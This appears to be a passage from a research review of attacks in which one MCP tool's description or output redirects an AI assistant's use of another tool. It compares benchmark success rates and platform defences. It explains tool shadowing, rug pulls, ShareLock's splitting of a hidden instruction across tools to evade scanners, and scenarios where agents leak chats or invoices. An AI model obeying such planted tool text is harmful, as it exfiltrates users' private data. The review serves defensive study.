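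Zhang and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, because a model needs some skill with tools to carry out an attack. But GPT-5 had a lower average attack success rate than GPT-4o-mini (37.2% compared with 58.6%), even though it completed more of the users' tasks.

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 31 types of attack and reports success rates for most of them, based on only ten runs each. Tool shadowing succeeded in eight runs. An attack in which a hostile tool took a legitimate tool's name and declared the original obsolete succeeded in all ten. A third attack, which relied on the model inferring from one tool's description that another tool should receive the same private data, succeeded in three.

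Ten runs can show that an attack is feasible, but they give only a rough rate. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The results for shadowing and replacement didn't depend on a single target, however. When Guo and colleagues tried both attacks on existing tools, shadowing succeeded in 70% to 80% of runs and replacement in 80% to 100%. They don't name the model they tested, so it's unclear whether a newer model would do better.

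### An instruction split across several tools

A scanner that checks one description at a time can miss an instruction split across several. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) exploits this using Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret into pieces. Anyone with enough pieces can recover the secret, but fewer pieces reveal nothing about it.

With two pieces required, the method amounts to drawing a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The sender picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

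f(x) = 7 + 3x

The pieces are the points f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16 on the line. Someone who has the first two can see that the line rises by 3 each time, and go back one step to the secret, f(0) = 7. Someone with only the first piece doesn't know the slope, so the secret could be any number. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that every value is equally likely.) To require *k* pieces, the sender replaces the line with a curve whose formula has powers of x up to *k* − 1.

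ShareLock uses secret sharing to split a malicious instruction into pieces, which it places in several tools' descriptions, disguised as harmless text. A later update to the server adds a trigger that combines them. Removing one suspicious tool may not stop the attack, because the remaining tools can still hold enough pieces to reconstruct the instruction.

Liu and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% across four scenarios and two MCP clients (the programs that connect an assistant to servers). Their tool descriptions also evaded scanners much better than attacks that put the whole instruction in one tool. The mathematics hides the instruction, but some text must still cause the pieces to be combined. A reviewer who checks every update could look for that text.

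ShareLock is mainly a way to hide an instruction. Its tools work together, and whether they then attack another developer's tool depends on the instruction. The 90% figure is therefore not a success rate for tool shadowing.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

A model sometimes writes a broken tool call, or answers without using a tool at all. The attack can't succeed in such a run, and researchers have to decide whether to count it. In this invented example, the choice changes which of two models looks safer:

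| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | 200 |
| Runs in which the model attempted the task | 120 | 190 |
| Successful attacks | 60 | 76 |
| Success rate over all runs | 30% | 38% |
| Success rate over attempted runs | 50% | 40% |

The rate over all runs estimates how often an attack would harm someone using the model. The rate over attempted runs is a better measure of whether the model can resist an attack while doing its job. The weaker model looks safer on the first measure only because it so often fails to do anything.

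MCP Security Bench calculates attack success rates over all cases, while MCPTox and MCP-ITP leave out invalid outputs. In MCP Security Bench, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average attack success rate, 19.7%, but it completed only 34.1% of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 84.3% for GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues therefore also score each model by multiplying the share of tasks it completed by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 ranks first on this score with 53.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B gets 27.4%.

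A high number of runs can make an experiment seem larger than it is. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment, in which hostile text told four small models to forward private notes to an outbox. The experiment had 10,200 recorded runs but only 180 different inputs, drawn from 15 tasks, and the models always gave the same answer to the same input.

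Ahmed and Abbas also found that their scoring program could report a successful attack only if a run was labelled "poisoned". When the model correctly completed a user's request that needed two tools, the program could count this as an attack in a poisoned run and as a success for the user in a clean one. After correcting this, they reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempts as ordinary completed tasks, which left three thefts of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. The corrected program could interpret the model's behaviour for 96 of the 180 inputs, so these four cases are 2.2% of all inputs or 4.2% of the interpretable ones. They warn against treating either figure as a general attack rate.

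The success rate also depends on which runs count as successes. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes 153 runs, and protected data got out in 114 of them. In six of those 114, the agent forwarded the data and the hostile tool disclosed nothing itself. The paper's rule for assigning responsibility excludes these six, which lowers the count to 108. That makes sense in a study of what tools leak, but the six runs could be the most important ones in a study of attacks between tools, because the attacker wants the assistant to forward the data.

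### Why the benchmarks can't be ranked together

GPT-4o-mini followed hostile descriptions in 61.8% of valid cases in MCPTox and 2.6% of cases in MCP Security Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar rates in both, 59.7% and 52.5%. The two models look about equally vulnerable in MCPTox, but GPT-4o-mini looks almost immune in MCP Security Bench.

The gap is more likely due to how the attacks are worded, since the different denominators can't explain a gap that large. An MCPTox description specifies when the model should act and gives a reason, such as secure routing for email, whereas the description attack in MCP Security Bench just adds a command to an otherwise normal description. Wang and colleagues found that bare commands from an older benchmark had almost no effect when placed in tool descriptions.

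The studies also differ in what they count as success:

| Study | What counts as success | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model writes a call that uses a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose | Valid outputs |
| Li and colleagues | The model calls the powerful tool that the attacker chose | Valid outputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | The attacker's goal is reached in the workspace | All cases |
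| Guo and colleagues | The model uses the hostile tool, or gives the result it was meant to cause | Ten runs |

Chord's 75% is a different kind of figure, the share of target tools against which hijacking worked at least once in five rounds. ShareLock's 90%, MCP-ITP's 84.2% and Chord's 75% can't be meaningfully ranked against each other. Comparisons within one table are safer, because the models at least faced the same attacks and were scored the same way.

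*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* uses a stricter definition of success, based on whether the tool ran and whether a separate server received the stolen data. The study covers 12 popular frameworks and lists references from one tool to another as one of 25 attack types. Results of this kind would be more useful for estimating harm than a count of suspicious tool calls, although they depend on the framework as well as the model.

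### What is known about newer models

The newest models tested in MCPTox, MCP-ITP and MCP Security Bench are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from August 2025. GPT-5's near-immunity to hostile tool results suggests that training can change attack success rates quickly, so rates for older models may not predict those for 2026 models well. They could be too low as well as too high, since GPT-5 followed hostile tool descriptions far more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

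Tenet's 2026 Sentry tests are more recent, but they used text written by an outsider, so they don't show whether a hostile tool's description could still redirect a trusted tool.

A model developer could answer this in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. It would have to report separately the cases where one developer's tool changes the use of another's, because a single rate for prompt injection could combine hostile web pages, emails and tool descriptions. It would also have to split those cases by whether the text came from a tool's description or its result. A test made up mostly of hostile results would have given GPT-5 an excellent score and missed the attack that worked about half the time.

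### Evidence of real attacks

In 2025, a malicious MCP server for sending email through the delivery service Postmark secretly copied real users' mail to an outsider. The case shows that people do install hostile servers, which most of the experiments above assume. But the server did not attack any other tool. Users had given it their mail to send, so its own code could copy the messages without misleading a model, and keeping it in a separate context would not have prevented the theft.

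There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals using one tool to attack another through an assistant. The closest evidence comes from researchers. Tenet's false error reports worked on agents at real companies, but Tenet's own researchers had sent them. Jaff and colleagues suspected prompt injection or redirection in nine of the removed GPTs, but this doesn't show that anyone lost data.

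Surveys of public servers don't show whether attacks occur in practice. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes a system that collects tool descriptions from public MCP servers and looks for tools that could take in outside text, collect private data or send it out. It then runs the tools to check that they can. This finds combinations an attacker could use, but doesn't show whether anyone has used them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* cites a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers had no authentication, so they accept requests without checking who sent them. This is careless, but it isn't evidence that the servers are hostile.

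The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. In the WhatsApp experiment, the attack would have appeared in the log as a message that the user approved and a trusted tool sent. A victim who learned that her messages had leaked might blame a stolen password, and the company behind the trusted tool would see only a valid request. Even an investigator with the full log would need the hostile tool's description from the day of the attack, which its developer could since have changed.

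Criminals may also have little need for these attacks yet. The Postmark package obtained users' emails by offering to send them, a method that works every time, whereas the success of tool shadowing depends on how the user's model happens to respond.

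## What platforms changed, tested against the cases

OpenAI and Anthropic now prohibit much of what plugins and MCP servers did to each other in the earlier cases. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid developers from writing anything for the model that manipulates how it selects or uses another developer's tools. OpenAI's example is an instruction to prefer one plugin over others, so Expedia's 2023 description would probably break the rule. A plugin also may not direct the model to finish the plugin's work by calling another company's plugin. Anthropic (2026), in a policy dated 15 April, bans tools that interfere with Claude's use of other tools. It also bans hidden or encoded instructions, which covers the invisible characters that Rehberger put in a tool description.

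These rules apply to the two companies' own directories. MCP itself is more permissive. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* notes that the MCP specification describes tools as model-controlled, meaning the model can find and call them on its own. The specification also lets a server change its tools after the user has approved them, and it recommends but does not require human approval of calls. A user's protection therefore depends mostly on which assistant she uses and where she found the server.

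### Who checks a changed description

When a developer submits a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI stores a copy of the server's tool names, descriptions and inputs. ChatGPT keeps using the approved copy even if the server starts sending something else. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each published server daily, and changed descriptions and new tools take effect only after they pass automated checks.

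OpenAI apparently used to have stricter requirements for plugin updates. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer had changed one tool description after approval and found that ChatGPT still used the old one. A reply explained that the change needed a new version of the plugin and another review. The automated checks save developers that wait. A review team now considers a blocked change if the developer appeals, but people may never see the changes that the software lets through.

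OpenAI's copy covers only the tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, changes to the server's code or results take effect immediately. A tool like Li and colleagues' YouTube companion could therefore pass every check, return accurate search terms for months and then start falsifying them without any change to its description.

Companies can also connect MCP servers that are not in the directory. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of such a server's tools, so changes apply only after an administrator publishes them. The administrator can see how existing tools differ from the old version, and new tools are off by default. This is stricter than the directory's treatment of updates, but the company has to do its own vetting of the server. ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server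 no longer matches its snapshot, so they may find out only when calls start to fail.

In Anthropic's directory, by contrast, a developer can change a listed server's tools just by deploying the change, and Claude picks it up the next time it connects. Anthropic tells developers that there is "no scheduled re-review", but its policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews". These can both be true if the ongoing reviews are spot checks or responses to complaints, but then a hostile tool description could be live for some time before anyone at Anthropic read it. Anthropic does run a security scan whenever a developer changes a listed plugin's files, and a reviewer has to approve changes to the tool names shown on a connector's listing page, though not to the tools themselves.

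Claude labels each connector to show how closely Anthropic has reviewed it, but the tools run the same way under all three labels. A Community connector has passed an automated scan. For a Verified connector, Anthropic has also run a functional test of each tool, but it cautions that verification "isn't a security audit". The user adds a Custom connector by its address, without any review.

For connectors from other developers, Anthropic's *Connector verification* advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how a tool behaves. This would not have helped with the fact-of-the-day server, whose tool would have returned the same fact before and after the attack began. The attack changed how the WhatsApp tool behaved, and a user who noticed would probably have suspected WhatsApp.

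Changes are also common. PromptArmor, a security vendor, tracked the connectors live on Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June. It found changes in the instructions for when the model should call a tool, in the data that tools request and in their permissions. Users were rarely notified or asked for consent again. The report's title, *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes*, would mean about 160 changes a day if it counts all the connectors together. Most were presumably ordinary maintenance, which makes the hostile ones harder to pick out. If a platform asked users to approve every change, most requests would be about corrected typos and new features.

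### Microsoft's finance agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (30 June 2026) describes what a changed description could do inside a company. In its example, a finance team builds an agent to help with suppliers' invoices. The agent can access the company's list of approved suppliers, Outlook, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves that server without a separate security review.

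| Step | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An update to the outside server changes its tool description but keeps the tool's name and the summary users see | The server already has approval |
| 2 | The new description tells the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next request, supposedly to detect fraud | The platform accepts new descriptions without asking anyone |
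| 3 | An analyst asks about a supplier, and the agent collects the invoices | The analyst has permission to see them |
| 4 | The agent sends the summary to the outside server along with the bank details | The company allows calls to that server |
| 5 | The server replies that the details are valid and passes the invoices to the attacker | The analyst sees a normal answer |

The attacker is whoever can update the outside server. The attack starts in a tool description, but it succeeds only if the hostile tool runs, because the invoices are sent out as one of that tool's inputs. It resembles Invariant Labs' private key experiment, with company records in place of a key.

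It's unclear how much of this has happened to anyone. Microsoft writes that the techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but says it won't disclose details of any affected organisation. The observations could be of criminal attacks or researchers' tests, and the finance team reads like an illustration. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) refers to data leaks in systems that use MCP, but a leak need not involve one tool attacking another. Both sources hint that such attacks may be occurring, but neither documents a case.

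Microsoft mainly advises treating a tool description like a system prompt, so that changes to it get the same review as changes to the agent's own instructions. This seems right, since the model reads both. Microsoft also recommends switching on only the tools an agent needs, scanning descriptions for commands, and requiring a person's approval for important actions. It also suggests inspecting the data in each outgoing call and blocking anything sensitive. That could stop the invoices at step 4 even if every earlier control had failed, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's text. But most of the controls are Microsoft products, and the company reports no test of them against this attack.

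### Controls on the description

The fact-of-the-day server is useful for comparing controls because it looked harmless when the user approved it, changed its description at the second launch and never had to run its tool. The original experiment tested only the confirmation dialog, so the effects of the other controls have to be inferred from how they work.

A store reviewer would have approved the server because nothing was wrong with it yet. After the second launch, the result would have depended on the store. OpenAI would have held the new description until it passed the checks. ChatGPT also takes the definitions from OpenAI's stored copy, so the server could not have sent a hostile description to just one user. Claude, however, takes them directly from the server. A Cursor user who found the server on a code-sharing site would have had no reviewer.

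Showing the user the full description has a similar weakness. She would have read one harmless line on the first day, so the assistant would have had to show her the text again after it changed. The display also has to reveal invisible characters and include the notes on each input, because an attacker could put the same instructions in those notes.

An assistant can detect the change by *pinning* the description. When the user approves a tool, the assistant runs the description through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. It stores the fingerprint, calculates a new one each time the server connects, and compares the two. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Understanding Data's *MCP Tool Poisoning* recommends refusing or reviewing any tool whose fingerprint has changed. This would have stopped the fact-of-the-day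 server at its second launch, however the attacker worded the new description.

A hash changes whether someone corrects a typo or inserts an attack, and it still matches if the description was hostile from the start. It also detects changes only in the text that was hashed. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read an MCP server's general instructions, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. These explain how tools work together, which makes them an obvious place for instructions about someone else's tools. OpenAI checks changes to them along with the tools, but an assistant that pinned only the descriptions would miss those changes.

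When the assistant detects a change, it can ask the user to approve it. The fact-of-the-day server's attack would probably have failed if the user had seen the old and new versions side by side, because a tool that returns trivia has no reason to mention WhatsApp. The finance agent's new description would be harder to reject, because sending invoices to a fraud detection service sounds plausible and the person approving the update might not know what the service needs. Someone who has already approved 20 harmless updates that month may not read the next one.

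Scanning can reduce the number of changes a person has to read. A scanner that ran again at the second launch would have had a good chance of catching the fact-of-the-day server's explicit orders about another tool. But Li and colleagues' automatically improved descriptions mostly evaded the scanners they tried. OpenAI's rule that a plugin may not direct the model to another plugin makes scanning a little easier, because a scanner can look for any such direction without deciding whether it is malicious. The scanner would still miss companion tools that name no other tool.

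### Controls during the conversation

The MCP specification recommends prefixes to tell servers' tools apart, but these would not have helped against the fact-of-the-day server, which did not use a copied name. An attacker can also include the prefix in his instructions, as Invariant Labs did when it used Cursor's label for the mail tool.

The confirmation dialog failed in the experiment because the stolen chats were out of view. ChatGPT's developer mode does better because users can expand a call and inspect the full input, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. This would show the chats after the long run of spaces, but only if the user opened the details of a message she had just asked to send and looked past the word "Hi".

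Whether an assistant asks for confirmation depends partly on how the developer labels the tool. Developers can label an MCP tool read-only, and both ChatGPT and Claude take this into account. Claude can run read-only tools without confirmation for each call, but it always asks before running tools labeled destructive. In developer mode, ChatGPT treats a tool without the read-only label as one that can change things. In the WhatsApp experiment, the assistant could have listed the chats without a prompt, but sending the message should still have triggered one.

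The read-only label means that a tool changes nothing, but the tool can still receive private data in its inputs. For example, the finance agent's outside server checks bank details, which is a lookup, so its developer could reasonably label it read-only. The invoices could then leave in a call that nobody had to approve. In June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users choose when connected apps ask for permission. The options OpenAI lists include asking every time and allowing all read actions. Users who allow all read actions to avoid constant prompts lose the chance to notice this kind of theft.

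Limiting which tools are active together would have stopped the fact-of-the-day server's attack. Anthropic lets users turn each connector on or off for a single conversation, and advises them to turn off the ones they aren't using. With the fact-of-the-day server off, its description should not be in the context when Claude writes the WhatsApp message. But the user had no reason to think that combining trivia and WhatsApp was dangerous, and few people will go through a list of connectors before every chat.

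ChatGPT users can select one or more apps for a single message. The results stay in the conversation so the user can keep discussing them. Hostile text in a result would stay too, even if the user didn't select that app again.

Separate contexts do the same job without relying on the user. The model that writes the WhatsApp message would see WhatsApp's tools and the user's request, but not the trivia server's description. However, a planner still has to decide which tool to use, and in some designs it reads every tool's description. If the planner followed instructions in the trivia server's description, it could pass the attacker's phone number to the WhatsApp context as the recipient. The WhatsApp context would accept the number because a phone number is a normal input for that field.

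### Which controls address which attacks

In this table, "tested" means researchers ran an attack of this type against a version of the control, sometimes only once. All other cells are inferences from how the controls work.

| Control | Description changed after approval | Description hostile from the start | Helpful-looking companion tool | Copied name or claimed topic | Outsider's text in a result |
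|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store review | Only if repeated after the change | Likely to catch explicit orders | Unlikely to catch it | Catches obvious copies | No effect |
| Showing the full description | Only if shown again | Helps if the user reads it | Little effect | Some effect | No effect |
| Pinning by hash | Detects the change | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Renewed approval | Helps if the user reads the change | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
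| Scanning | Only if repeated after the change | Caught 0.3% to 31.4% of disguised descriptions (tested) | Result scanner missed it (tested) | Catches near-copies of names | Catches some |
| Separate names | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops identical names only | No effect |
| Confirming calls | Missed it (tested) | Missed it (tested) | Little effect | Little effect | Catches odd requests |
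| Limiting active tools | Stops it if the tools are kept apart | Stops it if the tools are kept apart | Automatic filter mostly failed (tested) | Stops it if only the right tool is on | Can remove the private data or the way out |
| Separate contexts | Stops it unless the planner obeys | Stops it unless the planner obeys | Planner chose the hostile tool (tested) | Little effect | Depends on what may pass between contexts |

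Platforms have made the most progress on attacks by developers who alter an approved tool, known as rug pulls. Pinning a tool's description takes little effort, is reliable, and prevents these attacks almost completely. But many of the attacks disclosed since mid-2025 came from outsiders who had no tool to alter. Pinning does not stop a poisoned GitHub issue or a false Sentry report, because these arrive through tools whose descriptions never change.

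The tested cells are also mostly failures, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a new attack that beats a defence than one that doesn't. These failures therefore don't show that the untested controls would fail too. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many hostile descriptions their directory checks catch, so there is no good evidence that those checks work.

### What separation would cost

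The argument for a shared context is that tools can work together even if their developers don't know of each other or haven't agreed on a format. For example, OpenAI's instructions for company workspaces suggest using one app to retrieve internal data and another to create a ticket from it, in a single request.

Supporters of separation can answer that most requests need only one or two tools, so most of the text in a shared context is unnecessary. Sending a WhatsApp message, for example, did not require the fact-of-the-day server. They can also point out that separating tools adds less overhead than one might expect. The developers of IsolateGPT, which passes messages between isolated apps through a central hub, reported an overhead of less than 30% for three-quarters of the requests they tested.

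A ten-second answer would take at most three seconds longer, which is a modest delay for keeping a stranger's instructions away from the user's mail. The delay is longer for the remaining quarter of requests, and requests that involve several apps need the most extra model calls because every exchange goes through the hub. People want an assistant with many tools for these multi-app requests. The figure doesn't include the time users spend on permission prompts or the strain on their patience.

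Separation also can't filter out harm in data that the user wants to pass along. In Li and colleagues' test against IsolateGPT, the hostile tip calculator needed the taxi fare to do its job. Similarly, a system that isolated Sentry from the developer's terminal would still have to let error reports through in some form, or the coding agent couldn't fix the errors. Restricting the exchange to a file name and a line number would leave little room for an attacker's command, but it would also leave out the error message, which is often the most useful part. Emails and documents are just as hard to fit into a narrow format, and they are what people most often want an assistant to read.

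An assistant could get some of the benefit with less overhead by separating only the tool descriptions. One model would read all of them and return only the name of the tool to use. A second would write the call with only that tool's description in its context. The fact-of-the-day server could still mislead the first model into choosing the wrong tool, but its instructions about recipients would never reach the model that fills in the phone number. This would add a model call to each request but no prompts for the user. It would not protect against squatting or against instructions in a WhatsApp message that the second model has to read.
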